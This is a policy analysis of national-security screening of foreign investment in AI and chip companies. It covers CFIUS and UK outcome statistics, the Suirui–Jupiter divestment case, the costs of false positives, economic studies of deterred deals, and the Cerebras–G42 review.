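Failing to report a small investment can lead to a fine larger than the investment itself. According to Wiseman and Tang, the Treasury fined a US company $200,000 in July 2026 because a subsidiary had not reported a $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company.

### What an owner can do without stealing anything

Direct controls can burden far more people than a review of one shareholder does. A US export control in June 2026 led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide for 18 days. That episode prompted Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Even without such mistakes, direct controls would miss some of the harms governments fear from foreign owners.

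| Possible harm | Lab security and vetting | Export controls | Ownership review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker or employee steals weights | Can reduce it | Little help against theft | No help unless the thief is also an investor |
| A US company sells sensitive technology abroad | No help | Can stop it if the rules cover the item | No help if no foreigner buys a stake |
| A director passes on confidential plans | Little help if the director may see them | Help only with controlled technology | Can prevent it |
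| An owner changes the company's strategy | No help | No help | Can prevent it |
| An owner stops supplying domestic customers | No help | No help | Can prevent it |

The OpenAI conference room illustrates the third row. According to the Justice Department, executives there often discussed research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. A spy has to hide a recorder to hear this information, but a company may routinely share much of it with its directors. Security staff can't treat a director who reads the board papers as an intruder, and most business plans are not on any export control list.

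Investor influence is even harder to prevent with direct controls because, as Kilcrease pointed out, no technology has to leave the company. An investor could, for example, use its votes to delay a military contract. Export controls also do little to prevent a loss of supply, since they stop goods from going abroad but don't make an owner sell them at home. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, sees a pattern of CFIUS scrutinizing chips and advanced manufacturing more closely, with an emphasis on intellectual property, supply chains and continued US access to technology. Direct controls can help protect intellectual property but do much less to secure supply chains or continued access.

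An owner can also weaken the security that direct controls depend on. In the 2024 case that led to an $8.5 million fine, the majority shareholders removed the directors who were supposed to oversee security. A legal duty would still bind a lab after such a change, but officials would rely on managers whom the new owner could replace.

Screening owners does most to prevent theft at a lab that keeps outsiders out but trusts its investors, so poor security does not always strengthen the case for screening. In the earlier example, a hostile state's stake offered it a 10% chance of getting the weights, and blocking the stake cut its overall chance by 7 percentage points. If the lab let investors roam its networks, so that the stake offered a 50% chance, blocking it would cut the overall chance by 35 points. But if the lab were also so open to hackers that the state had a 90% chance of success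 without investing, the block would cut the overall chance by only 5 points.

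## How often screening errs

Lab security and export controls can't stop an owner from changing a company's strategy, so governments will probably keep screening owners. It therefore matters how often they get a deal wrong, but none of the many figures they publish about their decisions measures this.

### What happened to the deals of 2025

In 2025 CFIUS handled 207 notices and 140 declarations. Some deals were counted twice in those figures, so it formally examined at most about 3% of the 10,000 or more deals a year that Heifetz and Grotto think are within its reach.

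CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations filed in 2025, asked for a full notice in 36 cases and could reach no conclusion in 11. The parties withdrew the other one. The share for which it requested a full notice fell from 32% in 2022 to 15% in 2024, then rose to 26% in 2025, according to its annual report. Officials may have become more suspicious in 2025, or riskier investors may have chosen to file declarations instead of full notices.

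Of the 207 notices, 114 went to a full investigation. CFIUS cleared 15 with mitigation agreements, and the President prohibited two. Parties abandoned seven deals over security terms and three for commercial reasons.

Parties filed 207 notices but withdrew and refiled 37 of them within the year, so the notices covered about 170 deals. Nine of those deals, or 5.3%, ended on security grounds. Dividing by all 207 notices would understate the rate at 4.3%. Parties refiled another 14 notices in 2026, so those deals had no outcome yet, and the committee rejected three notices, which it can do when a filing is incomplete. The outcomes of the remaining 153 deals were roughly as follows.

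| Outcome | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared without conditions | 126 | 82% |
| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 | 10% |
| Abandoned over security terms | 7 | 5% |
| Abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 | 2% |
| Prohibited by the President | 2 | 1% |

The figure of 126 is what remains after subtracting every other outcome, since CFIUS doesn't publish it. It could be off by a few if some notices fall into two groups. If we count notices instead of deals, the committee cleared only 61% without conditions.

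Refiling also hides delay because it restarts the clock. Cases that the committee closed during an investigation took a median of 91 days, not counting funding lapses, but parties who refiled waited longer.

Counting presidential orders understates how many deals screening ends. Over the ten years to 2025, parties filed 2,263 notices, and presidents made decisions on nine of them, or 0.4%. In 2025 alone, parties abandoned seven deals over security terms with no public announcement by the President.

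CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed, using tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. In 2025 its staff identified thousands of candidates, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. In two more cases, the parties filed without a formal request after the committee contacted them. The Wire China, a news magazine, counted 98 unreported deals that the committee reviewed in 2024 and 12 filings that it requested. It is unclear whether the 98 should be compared with the 90 deals investigated in 2025 or the 62 official inquiries.

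Both presidential orders in the 2025 figures undid purchases that had already closed. They were presumably the orders against Suirui and HieFo, and CFIUS had to ask for a filing in the Suirui case. A search that starts from suspicion should find riskier deals than those in the ordinary queue. The result is weak evidence about the thousands of candidate deals that staff set aside.

### Britain and the European Union

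In Britain, the Investment Security Unit received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 15% more than the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The law firm Bristows reports that officials finished reviewing 1,220 and called in 54 of them for detailed scrutiny, along with six deals that nobody had notified.

Officials cleared 44 called-in deals during the year and issued nine final orders, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). A final order is a binding decision that imposes conditions on a deal or prohibits it. Eight let the deal proceed with conditions, as the law firm Katten notes. The ninth blocked a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, a British advanced-materials company.

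| | United States, 2025 | United Kingdom, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Filings** | 207 notices (about 170 deals) and 140 declarations | 1,324 notifications |
| **In-depth reviews** | 114 | 60 |
| **Cleared with conditions** | 15 | 8 |
| **Prohibited** | 2, both after closing | 1 |
| **Unfiled deals pursued** | 9 filings requested | 6 called in |

British officials issued orders equal in number to 0.7% of the notifications they reviewed. CFIUS imposed conditions on or ended 24 (16%) of the 153 notified deals with an outcome. The higher American rate does not show that CFIUS is stricter, because most American filings are voluntary and parties are more likely to volunteer when they expect trouble. In Britain, 86% of notifications were mandatory, and the duty to file also applies to British buyers. RUSI found that British acquirers took part in 52% of the deals that officials called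 in, Chinese acquirers in 30% and American ones in 23%. If the parties to all 10,000 deals within CFIUS's reach had to file, the same 24 interventions would amount to 0.24% of filings, about a third of the British rate.

CFIUS's total of 24 includes its seven abandoned deals, but the British total of nine orders excludes deals that buyers abandoned after a call-in. The British government has counted those withdrawals separately in its annual reports.

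British orders fell from 17 to nine while notifications rose, and Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) suggests that the government may be becoming more selective. That is possible, but the numbers are small. Even if orders arrived independently and at a steady rate, two successive years would differ by at least eight about one time in six. British prohibitions have gone from five to zero to one to one since 2022, and those numbers are also too small to infer a policy from.

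National governments screen deals in the EU, so there is no single EU body whose decisions could be compared with these. An EU-wide total combines broad screening systems with narrow ones, so its rate of intervention depends heavily on which countries contribute the most cases.

### Why none of this is an error rate

CFIUS's published counts are compatible with almost any error rate, because they don't show which of the deals it intervened in would have been harmless or which of those it cleared did harm. Excluding three deals that the parties dropped for commercial reasons, the committee intervened in 24 and cleared 126 without conditions. If 20 of the 24 would have done harm and one of the 126 will, then 17% of the interventions were unnecessary and the committee caught 95% of the harmful deals. The counts would be the same if two of the 24 would have done harm and eight of the 126 will,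 but then 92% of the interventions were unnecessary and the committee caught only 20% of the harmful deals.

More years of the same data would not show how often screening errs, because a blocked buyer never gets the chance to do harm. An investor's good behavior under a mitigation agreement also doesn't show whether the agreement was needed.

Officials could observe the cleared deals, but they publish almost nothing about them. Congress requires CFIUS to include in its annual report a detailed discussion of "all perceived adverse effects" of the deals within its authority. The section with that title lists the risks that the committee considers, such as a target's closeness to a military base, but describes no harm that a deal caused. Some of the evidence is no doubt classified, and there are no files on the deals that screening deterred.

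The more serious false positives made up at most 16% of the notified deals with an outcome in 2025, even if all 24 deals that CFIUS conditioned or ended were harmless. The limit rises to 18% if the review was also the real reason for the three commercial withdrawals. Screening therefore did not stop a large share of harmless filed deals that year. Critics could still be right about delay, which also affected most of the 126 cleared deals, and about deals that nobody filed.

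There is no comparable upper limit on misses. All one can do is count the cases that came to light.

### Suirui and Jupiter Systems

Jupiter Systems, a California company with about 30 employees, makes processors that connect many screens into one large display. Every branch of the US military has bought its products. On February 28, 2020, Suirui, a Beijing video-conferencing company, bought Jupiter for $7.5 million from a subsidiary of the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn.

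The Wire China found that Suirui had announced the purchase in a securities filing the month before. Suirui did not notify CFIUS, reportedly because the deal was small and compliance could be expensive. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026) does not allege that the companies broke any duty to file.

CFIUS first contacted Jupiter in March 2024, four years after the sale. Its emails bounced because the chief executive it wrote to had left. The companies filed a notice that October, and in December officials told them the danger was that someone could tamper with Jupiter's products to read government data or disable critical systems. One core concern was that China Mobile, a state-owned company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, held 8.9% of Suirui.

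The committee first proposed conditions, including limits on Suirui's access to Jupiter's systems, American citizens as top executives, independent cybersecurity audits and public disclosure of the foreign ownership. The companies rejected the conditions and broke off talks. In April 2025 the Treasury opened a formal review, and on July 8 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days. Officials extended the deadline twice, to February 3, 2026.

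The Justice Department sued six days after that deadline passed. This was the first time it had asked a court to enforce a presidential order under this law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). On May 26 Judge Amir Ali put Jupiter under a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court. The companies appealed within days (Mathur-Ashton, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*, 2026).

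Suirui had difficulty finding a buyer for Jupiter. It turned down an offer of less than $10.5 million from an American company, according to court filings, although that company's chief executive described the contact as only exploratory. A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not expect the Chinese government to approve a sale to an American buyer. By August 2026 Jupiter was close to bankruptcy, and its bank balance had recently been below $1 million, according to The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems, Part II*. If Jupiter fails, the military will lose a supplier it has used for more than twenty years.

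#### Was it a miss?

The public evidence on whether Suirui did harm is mixed. Jupiter's former chief executive says that Suirui's founder wanted the company's software code and customer data, and that he refused to hand them over. The former head of sales says that Suirui was a distant owner at first but got access to everything after installing a new chief executive in February 2024. Both men left after the founder took firmer control of Jupiter, so they may bear a grudge. The manager who testified about the sale, and who still worked for Jupiter, declared that Suirui had monitored the finances but had never sought the technical data. A lawyer asked a CFIUS official in court whether anyone had breached government systems through Jupiter's products. She replied that she couldn't answer without discussing classified information.

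Suirui and Jupiter argue that the government has shown no harmful act in the years since the sale. The court did not have to decide whether they were right, because both sides accepted that judges can't review the President's findings. On the merits, Judge Ali instead considered whether the companies had received a fair chance to answer the evidence, and he found that they had. He also found that Suirui's control posed an imminent risk, but that finding doesn't establish that any harm occurred. Lawsuits of this kind are therefore unlikely to supply the missing data on errors.

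Jupiter was a miss by the committee's own standard, because nobody examined the purchase for four years and the officials who eventually did thought it needed at least conditions. An outsider can't tell whether it was a miss by the stricter standard of actual harm. If Suirui would never have tampered with the products, the order was a false positive, and it helped bring a small company close to bankruptcy.

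Counting the sales that officials force after a deal closes gives a minimum number of deals they would have wanted to stop or impose conditions on, which is not quite the same as a count of harmful deals. The Wire China describes the order against Suirui as only the seventh in which a president unwound a deal, and the HieFo order came later, so the total is about eight.

The true number of misses by the committee's standard is surely higher. CFIUS often tries to negotiate the buyer's exit first, as it did with Suirui, and those agreements are confidential. Parties abandoned seven deals over security terms in 2025, and some of those deals may already have closed by then. If a miss typically takes four years to surface, most misses from 2023 onward have not yet been counted.

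Of Britain's 1,324 notifications, 42 came from parties asking the government to validate a deal that had closed without the required approval. That is about 3.6% of the filings under the mandatory rules. This is another minimum, because it excludes parties who broke the rules and did not report it. Most of the 42 deals may well have been harmless.

### What a screening body could publish

CFIUS could publish more without revealing secrets. It could track each deal from first filing to final outcome and publish totals for deals as well as notices. It could report how many deals it cleared without conditions, which readers now have to calculate by subtraction. For unfiled deals, it could publish how long each took to find and how many ended in clearance, conditions or a sale. If it had done this for 2024, outsiders would know whether the 11 filings it requested that year besides Jupiter's were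 false alarms.

The committee already checks whether it has missed deals by one small group of investors. A 2007 law requires an annual study of investors from countries that boycott Israel or fail to cooperate against terrorism. For 2025, CFIUS searched a commercial database for purchases of majority stakes by those investors, found 13, and confirmed that it had either reviewed each one or checked it through the procedures for unfiled deals. Applying the same method to Chinese investors would show how many of their known purchases never reached the committee. It would have had a good chance of finding the purchase of Jupiter, which Suirui bought outright. It would not find a minority stake with a board seat, or a purchase by a buyer the database lists under the wrong country.

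An outside auditor with security clearance could look for harm among cleared deals, say five years after each clearance, and publish only the totals. Finding no harm would still leave much doubt about the true rate. If a share r of cleared deals does harm, the chance of finding none among n deals is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an r of roughly 3/n. An auditor who checked all 126 deals from 2025 and found no harm could rule out only rates above about 2.4%, with 95% confidence. Finding none over ten similar years would lower the limit to about 0.24%. Both limits assume that the auditor would recognize the harm, which is optimistic for espionage.

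Officials could also measure their own consistency without waiting for harm to occur. Suppose two teams separately judge the same 100 files and disagree about whether to intervene in 20. At least one team is wrong about each of those 20, so the teams make at least 20 mistakes in 200 judgments, an average error rate of at least 10%. Agreement would be less informative, because both teams might be too cautious in the same way.

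The missing outcomes are harder to observe. A government could take borderline deals in which any harm would be modest, clear a random half without conditions, and compare what happened in the two halves. No government would or should do this with missile parts, but the experiment might be acceptable for conditions that officials impose mainly out of habit.

A screening body can name at least some deals, as Britain's does. The British government must publish notice of every final order, as its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains, but has no duty to publish anything about individual deals before then. Its annual reports also include more than the law requires. The 2023–24 report, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, added the average time to a final order and a breakdown by sector of deals that parties withdrew after a call-in.

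CFIUS must keep filings confidential, so it would need a change in the law to name deals as freely. Heifetz and Grotto propose a more modest step, that the committee publish anonymized versions of the analyses in which it decides whether a deal falls within its authority. These would not bind the committee in later cases, but they would spare some parties the cost of working out the answer themselves. Because there are so few interventions, even anonymous details could identify a company, so the committee might have to delay publication by a year or two or combine several cases.

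The best source on deals that nobody attempts is probably the lawyers who advised against them. The lawyers whom Heifetz and Grotto consulted had together advised on tens of thousands of deals, but the paper gives no count of the ones that clients dropped or shrank. A confidential annual survey of a random sample of law firms could collect that number, along with each investor's home country and the type of target. The firms would have a motive to exaggerate, so the survey would need to collect dates and sums for individual deals instead of general impressions.

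## What false positives cost

CFIUS conditioned or ended at most 24 harmless deals in 2025, but harmless investors may still have paid a lot for screening, because most of the burden falls on deals that nobody blocks. Heifetz and Grotto divide screening into three layers, which are legal assessment, reviews, and conditions and blocks. They think legal assessment probably costs the most, but they base this on consultations with lawyers, not on measurement.

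### Working out whether to file

CFIUS publishes almost no precedents, so lawyers sometimes have to debate whether a deal even falls within its jurisdiction. In antitrust law, by contrast, companies can check a deal against a published dollar threshold.

Some of this work can't make anyone safer. A company that moves shares between its own subsidiaries, without adding owners or giving existing ones new rights, may still need advice on whether to file. CFIUS said in 2008 that such reorganizations generally don't concern it, but its mandatory filing rules don't expressly exempt them.

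If legal advice alone cost $20,000 a deal, the invented figure used earlier, the first layer would total $200 million a year. The third layer would total about the same if each of the 24 deals that CFIUS conditioned or ended in 2025 cost the country about $8 million, or if each of the 234 agreements and sets of conditions in force cost its company about $850,000 a year. Neither figure seems far-fetched for a company that has to pay for a security officer, a separate network and outside audits. Legal assessment could therefore be the most widespread cost but not the largest.

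Companies harmed by false positives seldom complain in public. In a study of the 2018 law, Bauerle Danzman (2025) argues that businesses are least able to organize against a proposal when officials treat it as a security matter and its costs are highly uncertain. The companies' silence is therefore weak evidence that the costs are small.

### Filing and waiting

The government's own fees are modest. Under the schedule the Treasury introduced in 2020, declarations are free, as are notices for deals below $500,000. For larger deals, the notice fee rises with the deal's value, up to $300,000 for deals of $750 million or more, and never exceeds 0.15% of that value.

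Advisers cost more than filing fees. *Mild Deglobalization* (Eichenauer and Wang, 2024) cites a 2018 French government estimate that 90% of buyers used outside counsel and paid 3.5% to 4% of the deal's value for it. On a $10 million investment, that would be at least $350,000, compared with a CFIUS filing fee of $7,500. The percentage is very unlikely to hold for very large deals, since 4% of $1 billion is $40 million, and it may include advice that buyers would have needed even without screening.

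Many parties file just to be safe. In 2020 EU governments received almost 1,800 deals for approval, and about 79% of them did not need formal screening. By 2022 that share had dropped to roughly 45%. Parties may have learned which deals they didn't need to file, or officials may have become more suspicious.

In the United States, a deal that goes to an investigation typically takes about 90 days. Heifetz and Grotto report that officials often ask duplicative questions, partly to show that they have taken even remote risks seriously, and that this can push a case past its deadline. They want the Treasury to appoint an "Efficiency Advocate" to cut needless questions and to publish how many questions officials asked and how long parties waited before hearing of a concern.

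The 90 days exclude the funding lapses, which paused the deadlines for 2025 cases for more than 120 days in total. A case that needed the full 90 days and was open through every lapse would have taken about seven months. A startup spending $1 million a month would have needed $7 million in the bank to survive the wait. According to CFIUS, the lapses also delayed the acceptance of new filings, so some parties had to wait for their review periods to begin. Delay can affect bigger companies too. The chipmaker Cerebras put off its stock market listing while the committee examined G42's stake.

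Startups used to be able to take an investor's money before CFIUS cleared the deal. The investor bought in as a passive shareholder and took a board seat only after clearance. In May 2023 the committee ended this option for companies whose technology triggers a mandatory filing. If the investor is to get a board seat later, the parties must now file 30 days before it receives any shares. Heifetz and Grotto see no security benefit in the change, because the investor had no special rights while it waited. They may slightly understate the benefit, since a startup that needs more money from a shareholder may listen to it even if it has no board seat. But the change clearly delays funding for the companies CFIUS most wants to protect.

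Other investors avoid the wait by taking less than 10%. If the Singapore fund cut its planned stake in the chip startup from 15% to just under 10%, the startup would raise about a third less from it at the same share price. The startup would also lose a potentially useful director.

### Conditions and blocks

Few companies face conditions or blocks, but these can cost each of them a great deal. A company under conditions pays for audits and security staff, and may also be worth less. Eichenauer and Wang point out that conditions can limit the company's business, and that they lead future buyers to expect government monitoring, which lowers the investor's resale price.

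All three layers leave out the deals that screening deterred. Economists have tried to estimate how many such deals there were by comparing screened industries with unscreened ones.

### What the economic studies found

Darius Miller, David Godsell and Ugur Lel studied how the 2007 law affected takeovers of American companies (SMU Cox School of Business, 2020). Eichenauer and Wang studied mergers and stake purchases in 43 countries. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, review the evidence on startups, much of it from Paine's study of the 2018 law.

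| | US takeovers after the 2007 law | Cross-border deals in 43 countries | US startups after the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Listed US companies, 1990–2016 | Mergers and stake purchases, 2007–2022 | Venture funding before and after the law |
| **Comparison group** | Companies in industries that CFIUS did not list as critical | Sectors and countries without screening in the same years | Startups outside the 27 industries that first had a mandatory filing rule |
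| **Estimated fall** | 0.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of a foreign takeover | 12% to 16% in newly screened sectors | 10% in startups funded; 39% in startups funded by Chinese investors |

Half a percentage point is a large fall, because in a typical year buyers of any nationality took over only 2.1% of the companies in the sample. Miller and his colleagues found no change in takeovers by American buyers or in foreign purchases worth less than $100 million, so a general slump in the screened industries is an unlikely explanation. The study's main weakness is that the Treasury finalized the new rules in November 2008, during the financial crisis, when foreign buyers may have had other reasons to avoid those industries. The study also covers only listed companies, so it can't show what happened to startups.

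Eichenauer and Wang put the average loss at 20 to 27 deals per country. Deals between European countries are mostly exempt from screening, and their number did not fall. Screened and unscreened sectors had also followed similar trends beforehand. But the 12% figure is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 21%. An earlier study by Albori and colleagues, covering 17 OECD countries, found no fall in foreign investment from screening.

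The method can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose two sectors each attract 100 deals, and screening in one leads investors to move six deals to the other. The screened sector now has 94 deals and the unscreened one 106, a gap of 11%, although no deal has disappeared. If the second sector is in another country, the country that screens has lost six deals, about half the loss the comparison suggests.

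Paine's results suggest that the damage from the 2018 law spread beyond Chinese investors. They had taken part in about 10% of funding rounds in the affected industries, so a 39% cut should have directly removed about 4% of rounds. Yet the number of startups that raised venture money fell by 10%. American funds that used to invest alongside Chinese ones also cut their US investments by about 29% relative to their investments elsewhere. Biotech startups with Chinese backers became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to other firms.

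The comparison group is again the weak point. Officials chose the 27 industries because they were sensitive, and the trade war and new export controls hit some of the same industries around the same time. Funds that moved from a screened industry to an unscreened one would also have widened the measured gap.

### Which of the lost deals were harmless?

A fall in investment counts against screening only to the extent that the lost deals were harmless. The law is meant to stop harmful deals, and none of these studies can separate them from the harmless ones. Eichenauer and Wang acknowledge this, but they suspect that uncertainty and legal costs explain much of the fall, because governments formally block so few deals. The small number of blocked deals is weak evidence, since a government never has to block a hostile investor who gives up early.

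Other details give more reason to think that screening deterred low-risk investments. The fall came from minority stakes, while majority purchases increased, even though a majority owner can usually do more damage. Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, in *Investment Screening and Venture Capital*, found that screening in Europe reduced venture deals more among purely financial investors than among strategic ones, who are presumably more interested in a company's technology. But financial investors can also move their money elsewhere more easily.

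The evidence on investors' nationality is less clear. Maastricht University's *Screening or deterring investments into the European Union?* describes larger falls in investment in EU countries that adopted screening, but the researchers could not trace them to Chinese or state-controlled buyers. Eichenauer and Wang attribute the fall partly to state-linked and American investors in their summary, but conclude in their introduction that no particular type of investor drove it.

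They also found that the effect faded after two years. Investors deterred by new and confusing rules might well return once their lawyers understood them. Hostile investors could also have learned how to pass the screening.

The base rate of harmful deals limits how many of the lost deals could have been harmful. If that rate is b and screening eliminates a share D of all deals, at least 1 − b/D of the lost deals were harmless, even if screening eliminated every harmful deal. With a 12% fall in deals and a 2% base rate, at least 83% of the lost deals were harmless. Nearly all of them could have been harmful only if the base rate in these sectors was about 12%.

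The limit is looser for Chinese venture investors, because their deals fell by 39% and probably include a higher share of harmful ones. If one in five of their deals would have done harm, at least about half of the lost deals were harmless. All these figures assume that the estimated declines are correct.

Some evidence suggests that foreign investors learn from the startups they fund. Paine and colleagues describe research by Akcigit and others on foreign companies that invested in US startups between 1976 and 2015. After an investment, patenting in the startup's field rose in the investor's home country. The effect was two to three times as large as average when the investor was Chinese. Paine and colleagues also found that after the 2018 law, Chinese biotech startups fell further behind American ones with the same Chinese investors.

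The law therefore probably slowed the flow of knowledge to China. But slowing a Chinese company's drug development does not make Americans safer, so the studies show how harm could occur, but not that it did.

Whether barriers to foreign corporate investors are worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm one assumes. In Akcigit and his coauthors' model, raising them could be worthwhile if leaked knowledge has a security cost equal to 2.3% of GDP, a figure based on past US spending on nuclear deterrence. That is roughly $700 billion a year in today's economy, a very large loss to attribute to stakes in startups. Under more modest assumptions, lowering the barriers is better in the model. Adão and Kooi (2026) argue in *Who Can Control Our Firms?* that some regulation is justified because companies ignore how their ownership affects bargaining between governments in a crisis. This is a reason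 to accept some private losses, but it doesn't establish that any particular deal should be stopped.

### Who pays

Sellers lose money when the highest bidder is foreign and isn't allowed to buy. According to SMU Cox School of Business, Miller put the cost to shareholders in the billions of dollars. He asked whether blocking the Chinese company Ant Financial from buying MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, had improved national security.

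Shareholders can lose money even if nobody has bid for their company, because a share price reflects some chance of a takeover at a premium. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* reports that after CFIUS stopped a deal, share prices fell in response across the target's industry. Frattaroli estimated a similar loss after France tightened its rules.

Rivals may gain, however. Connell and Huang, cited by Eichenauer and Wang, found that the shares of potential American competitors rose by about 2% after the government prohibited a foreign acquisition. A competitor benefits if the target loses a rich backer, and again if it can buy the target cheaply, as National Semiconductor did with Fairchild. Both findings can be true because the same company may gain as a competitor and lose as a possible takeover target.

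If an American rival buys at a discount from an American seller, the money the seller loses stays in the country. Fairchild's owner was French, so the United States may even have gained from the lower price. But founders and their early investors will notice that they can't rely on being able to sell to foreign bidders, and may put less into the next company.

False positives probably burden investors from allied countries mostly with legal work and delay. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* finds that 92% of CFIUS denials went to Chinese buyers.

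### Can domestic capital fill the gap?

One could argue that the United States has so much capital that if a startup is good, an American investor will take the blocked foreigner's place. The country would then lose almost nothing by blocking a harmless deal, and officials could block deals on slight suspicion.

The studies offer little evidence that other investors replace the foreign money lost to screening. American buyers did not take over more companies after the 2007 law, and *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* also finds that domestic buyers did not make up for the foreign takeovers lost after CFIUS denials. Paine found no offsetting rise in venture money from other investors after 2018. One reason is that Chinese investors had offered more than money. American biotech startups with Chinese investors were 22% more likely than others to register drug trials in China.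 Startups that had raised Chinese money also struggled to raise more funding, perhaps because new investors wondered what was wrong with them.

Kateeva, an American startup, made printers for manufacturing OLED displays for televisions and phones. American venture funds backed it early on, but many had turned to software by the time it needed money to expand. In 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display makers. A debt deal in 2019 gave Chinese investors more control. Senior engineers began to leave, and important manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China.

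If the government had blocked the 2016 round, it might have kept the technology at home, or the company might have failed sooner, depending on whether anyone else was willing to invest. The government could have offered the money itself, but Paine and colleagues cite a review by Lerner, who concluded that dozens or even hundreds of public efforts to promote startups had failed for each one that worked.

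It is harder to know whether American money could replace foreign money in AI, where a single funding round can reach tens of billions of dollars. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese company SoftBank. An ordinary venture fund can't replace an investor of that size, but big technology companies, the largest asset managers or stock market investors might. These investors already know the leading developers well, so they probably wouldn't become suspicious of a lab that lost a foreign backer, as they would of an obscure startup.

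Paine's estimates don't cover funding on this scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab worth $300 billion wants to raise $30 billion and loses a foreign investor. If it must accept a 5% lower valuation to replace that investor, the new shareholders get 9.5% of the company instead of 9.1%, which transfers about $1.4 billion to them from the existing shareholders. The lab can still buy as many chips. If it finds no replacement and the round shrinks by $5 billion, the country loses whatever that money would have built.

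Even if the lab replaces all the blocked foreign money, blocking it still does harm. If the new money comes from a technology company that also supplies the lab with computing power, the lab becomes more dependent on that company. If it comes from a pension fund, the fund has less to invest in other companies. The United States relies on foreign capital because it saves too little to fund all its own investment, so domestic money that goes to an AI lab may leave a biotech startup short of funding.

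Paine's results are probably a better guide than OpenAI's fundraising for the chip startup that the Singapore fund wanted to back. Many American funds could afford to buy the 15% stake instead. But they would know less about the startup, might take the Singapore fund's departure as a bad sign, and might not have the same contacts in Asia. The startup could run out of money while it looked for a willing fund.

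## Past chip deals judged with hindsight

In 2024 Cerebras, a California company that designs AI chips, was in much the same position as the startup in the Singapore example. It needed money to grow, and a foreign company was offering it. Officials have worried about chip deals since Fujitsu bid for Fairchild in the 1980s, so some cases are old enough to compare what officials feared with what happened. But a good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was sound, so what officials could have known at the time also matters.

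### Cerebras and its largest customer

Most chipmakers cut a silicon wafer into many small chips. Cerebras makes the whole wafer into one chip the size of a dinner plate, so that data travels a shorter distance. In a draft prospectus from June 2024, Cerebras described the chip as the only one of its kind on the market. But few customers wanted it at first. In 2022 the company took in $24.6 million and lost $177.7 million.

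G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the customer that changed this. Its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 provided 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*. Cerebras's other customers together spent $17.7 million in those six months.

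G42 also gave Cerebras the cash to build the equipment it was ordering. In April 2024 G42 agreed to order at least $300 million of equipment and services, and a month later it paid that sum in advance, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كيف حول الاستثمار الإماراتي شركة خاسرة إلى جوهرة تكنولوجية في أمريكا؟* (2026). The payment accounts for nearly all of the $311 million in cash that Cerebras's operations brought in during the first half of the year. In May G42 promised that it or its partners would buy about $1.43 billion more.

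That May, G42 also agreed to buy 22.9 million new shares for $335 million, which would give it more than 5% of the company. G42's orders were worth about five times as much, but CFIUS could review only the share purchase.

#### The review

Officials had good reason to look closely at G42. It had close ties to Huawei until 2024, when it cut them and signed a security agreement with the US government so that Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on*. Officials also knew much more about G42 than about most investors. A CIA operative had investigated G42's links with China and later helped Abu Dhabi meet American security demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*.

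Cerebras and G42 first filed a voluntary notice with CFIUS for a purchase of voting shares. They then changed the deal to non-voting shares, argued that CFIUS had no authority over it, and in September 2024 asked to withdraw the notice. Their argument was plausible but incomplete, because a non-voting stake can still be a covered investment if it comes with technical access.

The purchase seemed close to approval in late 2024, according to CP24, but then the administration changed. Trump had not yet filled the Treasury post that oversees CFIUS, and lawyers said that career staff were reluctant to approve a politically risky deal while the government was cutting thousands of jobs. If that account is right, the last few months of the review had little to do with new evidence about G42.

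On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the deal. The company said it had resolved "all open issues", according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). That phrase does not make clear whether the companies accepted conditions.

#### What the delay cost

Cerebras filed publicly for a stock market listing in September 2024 but did not list until May 2026. The CFIUS review was over for most of that time, so it does not explain the whole delay.

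| Period | Length | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Public filing to clearance, March 2025 | 6 months | The review, dependence on G42 and a weak market for listings |
| Clearance to withdrawal of the filing, October 2025 | 6 months | Market conditions and dependence on G42, but no review |
| Withdrawal to listing, May 2026 | 7 months | The need for a new filing with updated accounts |

Investors would still have had some of their worries if CFIUS had approved the purchase in a day. The Next Platform doubted that Wall Street would like a company with "basically only one customer that matters". Cerebras had also warned in its draft prospectus that it needed US licenses to export to the Emirates and that its financial controls had material weaknesses. Fortune (2026) reports that an old accounting case involving the chief executive, Andrew Feldman, had also troubled investors.

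Higher interest rates had made investors wary of unprofitable companies, and only a handful of technology companies had gone public since 2021, according to NBC 6's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. Two days after the clearance, Trump announced sweeping tariffs, stock markets fell and several companies postponed their listings. CFIUS may deserve some blame for the timing, since Cerebras might have listed before markets fell if the review had finished in December.

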